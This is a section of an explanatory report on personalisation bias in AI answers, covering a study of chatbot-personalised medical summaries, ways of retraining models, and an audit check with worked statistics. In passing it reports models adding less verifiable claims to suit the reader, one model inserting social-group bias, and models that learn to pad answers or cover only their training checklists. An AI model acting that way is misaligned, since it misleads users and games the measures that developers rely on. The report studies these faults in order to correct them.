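Another approach is to let people ask questions first and then write an explanation around them. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 American adults who had no medical training. Each person read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other pieces of research, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then used the conversation to write them a new summary.

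The 50 participants averaged 9.83 on comprehension with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50, 27 did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine aspects of quality, including how well they explained unfamiliar ideas.

Personalisation may explain only part of the gain. Participants always read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped, and they may have learned some of the answers while questioning the chatbot. The summaries also differed in length and style. The gain did not reliably vary with education or health literacy, but 50 people are too few to rule out a difference, and they were probably more health-literate than average. The study is some evidence that people understand more when an explanation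 responds to their questions, but it can't show whether this would shrink a gap between groups.

The researchers measured the drawbacks of personalisation in a separate test, in which five models wrote summaries using participants' profiles or earlier requests. When GPT-5.2 received a profile as a list of attributes, its summaries met 55% of participants' requests for further explanation, up from 33% without personalisation. But the share of its added explanations that an AI judge could verify fell from 64% to 51%. The judge had only five short extracts from medical papers for each check, so an unverified claim could still be true. Even so, all five models' verification scores fell when they received a profile, which suggests they were adding less reliable material to suit the reader.

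How the profile was written also mattered. When the profile was a first-person life story, Qwen3-4B introduced or reinforced a bias about a social group in 6.5% of its summaries, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did so in none of theirs. Developers who want personalised explanations should check the added claims as carefully as the original ones, and base the explanation on what the user has asked rather than on a story about who they are.

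### Changing the training

Training can address differences caused by cues that a filter can't detect, such as dialect, but it costs the most and can have side effects. Zhang and colleagues list several retraining methods for reducing bias and note that these methods need a lot of labelled data. The work they cite mainly concerns social bias, often gender bias, rather than missing facts. Developers should therefore treat the following four remedies as untested on informativeness until they have compared fact recall between groups.

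The most direct correction is to train on paired examples that differ only in the user cue. The developer writes two versions of a question, one from a teacher and one from a cleaner, and trains the model towards the same full answer for both. The full answer is important because a model trained only to make the two answers similar could make both uninformative. Similarity can also be hard to achieve. Demir and colleagues penalised inconsistent answers but still found unequal savings advice. The training data should also include pairs in which the cue ought to change the answer, such as a question about warfarin with and without a mention of pregnancy. Otherwise the model may learn to ignore relevant cues too.

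Developers can also replace raters' overall preferences with rewards based on fact checklists. A checklist gives the same credit for the ibuprofen warning whoever asks, so a rater's guess about what a cleaner can handle no longer affects the reward. But a model trained on these rewards can still answer the two groups differently. Suppose it starts by giving the full warfarin answer, with a fact recall of 13/14, to 50% of teachers and 20% of cleaners, and the 9/14 answer to the rest. Under the tuning formula in the previous section, with β at 0.2, those rates would rise to about 81% and 51%, leaving the gap at 30 points. With β at 0.05, both rates would exceed 98%.

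A model trained with checklist rewards can learn to pad its answers. It can also learn to cover the training checklists and neglect facts those checklists leave out, so the developer should test it with new ones.

A broader pool of raters could help if the gap comes from raters' mistaken guesses about other people. Users who left school early could judge answers to their own questions, which would show whether they prefer the shorter ones. But raters can't penalise an omission they don't notice. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, people's ratings of the summaries barely correlated with their comprehension (at most 0.08 in either direction). So broader pools are probably more useful for improving tone and clarity than for finding missing facts.

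The last remedy changes the goal of training. Ordinary training raises the average score, which can favour a large group over a small one. Suppose 90% of users belong to group A, with a fact recall of 0.80, and 10% belong to group B, with 0.60. One change to the model would raise A to 0.83 and leave B alone, adding 0.027 to the overall average. Another would raise B to 0.80 and leave A alone, adding only 0.020. Training for the average would favour the first change, although the second would close the gap. A developer can instead train the model to maximise the score of the worst-served group:

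maximise min(R_A, R_B)

Here *R_A* and *R_B* are the two groups' average fact recall. The developer needs to know which group each training example represents. This is easy for invented prompts and harder for real conversations. This goal also does not protect the better-served group. If B stays at 0.60, A can fall from 0.80 to 0.61 without changing the result, so the developer should add a rule that no group may fall below its starting score.

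### Checking for levelling down

A company that wants to remove a gap quickly can always do so by telling everyone less. Suppose it tries two corrections:

| Version | Fact recall, group A | Fact recall, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Shorter answers for everyone | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Core facts for everyone | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Shortening the answers closes the gap completely and reduces personalization bias to zero, but group A loses more than a quarter of its information and group B gains nothing. The worst-group score does not reflect the loss either, because it is 0.65 before and after. Including the core facts leaves a small gap but is clearly the better correction. To see this, the auditor has to compare each group's score with its earlier score.

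### An acceptance check

The auditor should set the conditions for accepting a correction before seeing the results. The auditor should test the correction with new questions and checklists, and run the questions through the finished product with its normal settings. Four conditions cover the main ways a correction can fail.

1. Fact recall rises for the worse-served group, by an amount that matters to users.
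2. Fact recall does not fall for any other group by more than a small margin fixed in advance, and no group becomes less likely to get an essential fact or more likely to get a dangerous error.
3. Wanted tailoring survives. The auditor includes prompts in which the cue should change the answer, and checks that it still does. A pregnant user should still hear that warfarin can harm the baby, and someone who asks for plain words or a yes or no should still get them.
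4. The improvement extends to cues that the developer did not use while designing the correction. If the developer worked with stated jobs, the auditor should also try names, dialects, stored memories and short questions.

Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of the last kind with three phrases from real users' messages, including "As a father". With their method, accuracy with each phrase stayed within 0.2 percentage points of accuracy without it. But all three phrases were explicit statements about the user, so the test provides little evidence about subtler cues.

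Checking that nobody loses information takes more data than it might seem. Suppose an auditor asks 200 independent questions before and after a correction, and Group B's fact recall rises by an average of 0.10 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is 0.25 ÷ √200, or about 0.018, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.065 to 0.135, clearly above zero.

Group A's recall falls by an average of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 90% interval runs from about −0.033 to 0.013. If the auditor had set the largest acceptable loss at 0.03, the correction would fail, because the interval includes slightly larger losses. With 400 questions and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from about −0.026 to 0.006 and the correction would pass.

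If a correction fails only because the interval is too wide, the auditor should test more questions before rejecting it. If it fails on tailoring or on unseen cues, more data won't help, and the developer has to change the correction.

The developer should repeat the check for each important subject and after changing the model, system prompt or memory feature. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the instruction to ignore identity cut gpt-oss-20B's personalization bias on exam questions by 86% but increased its bias in refusing harmful requests by 70%.
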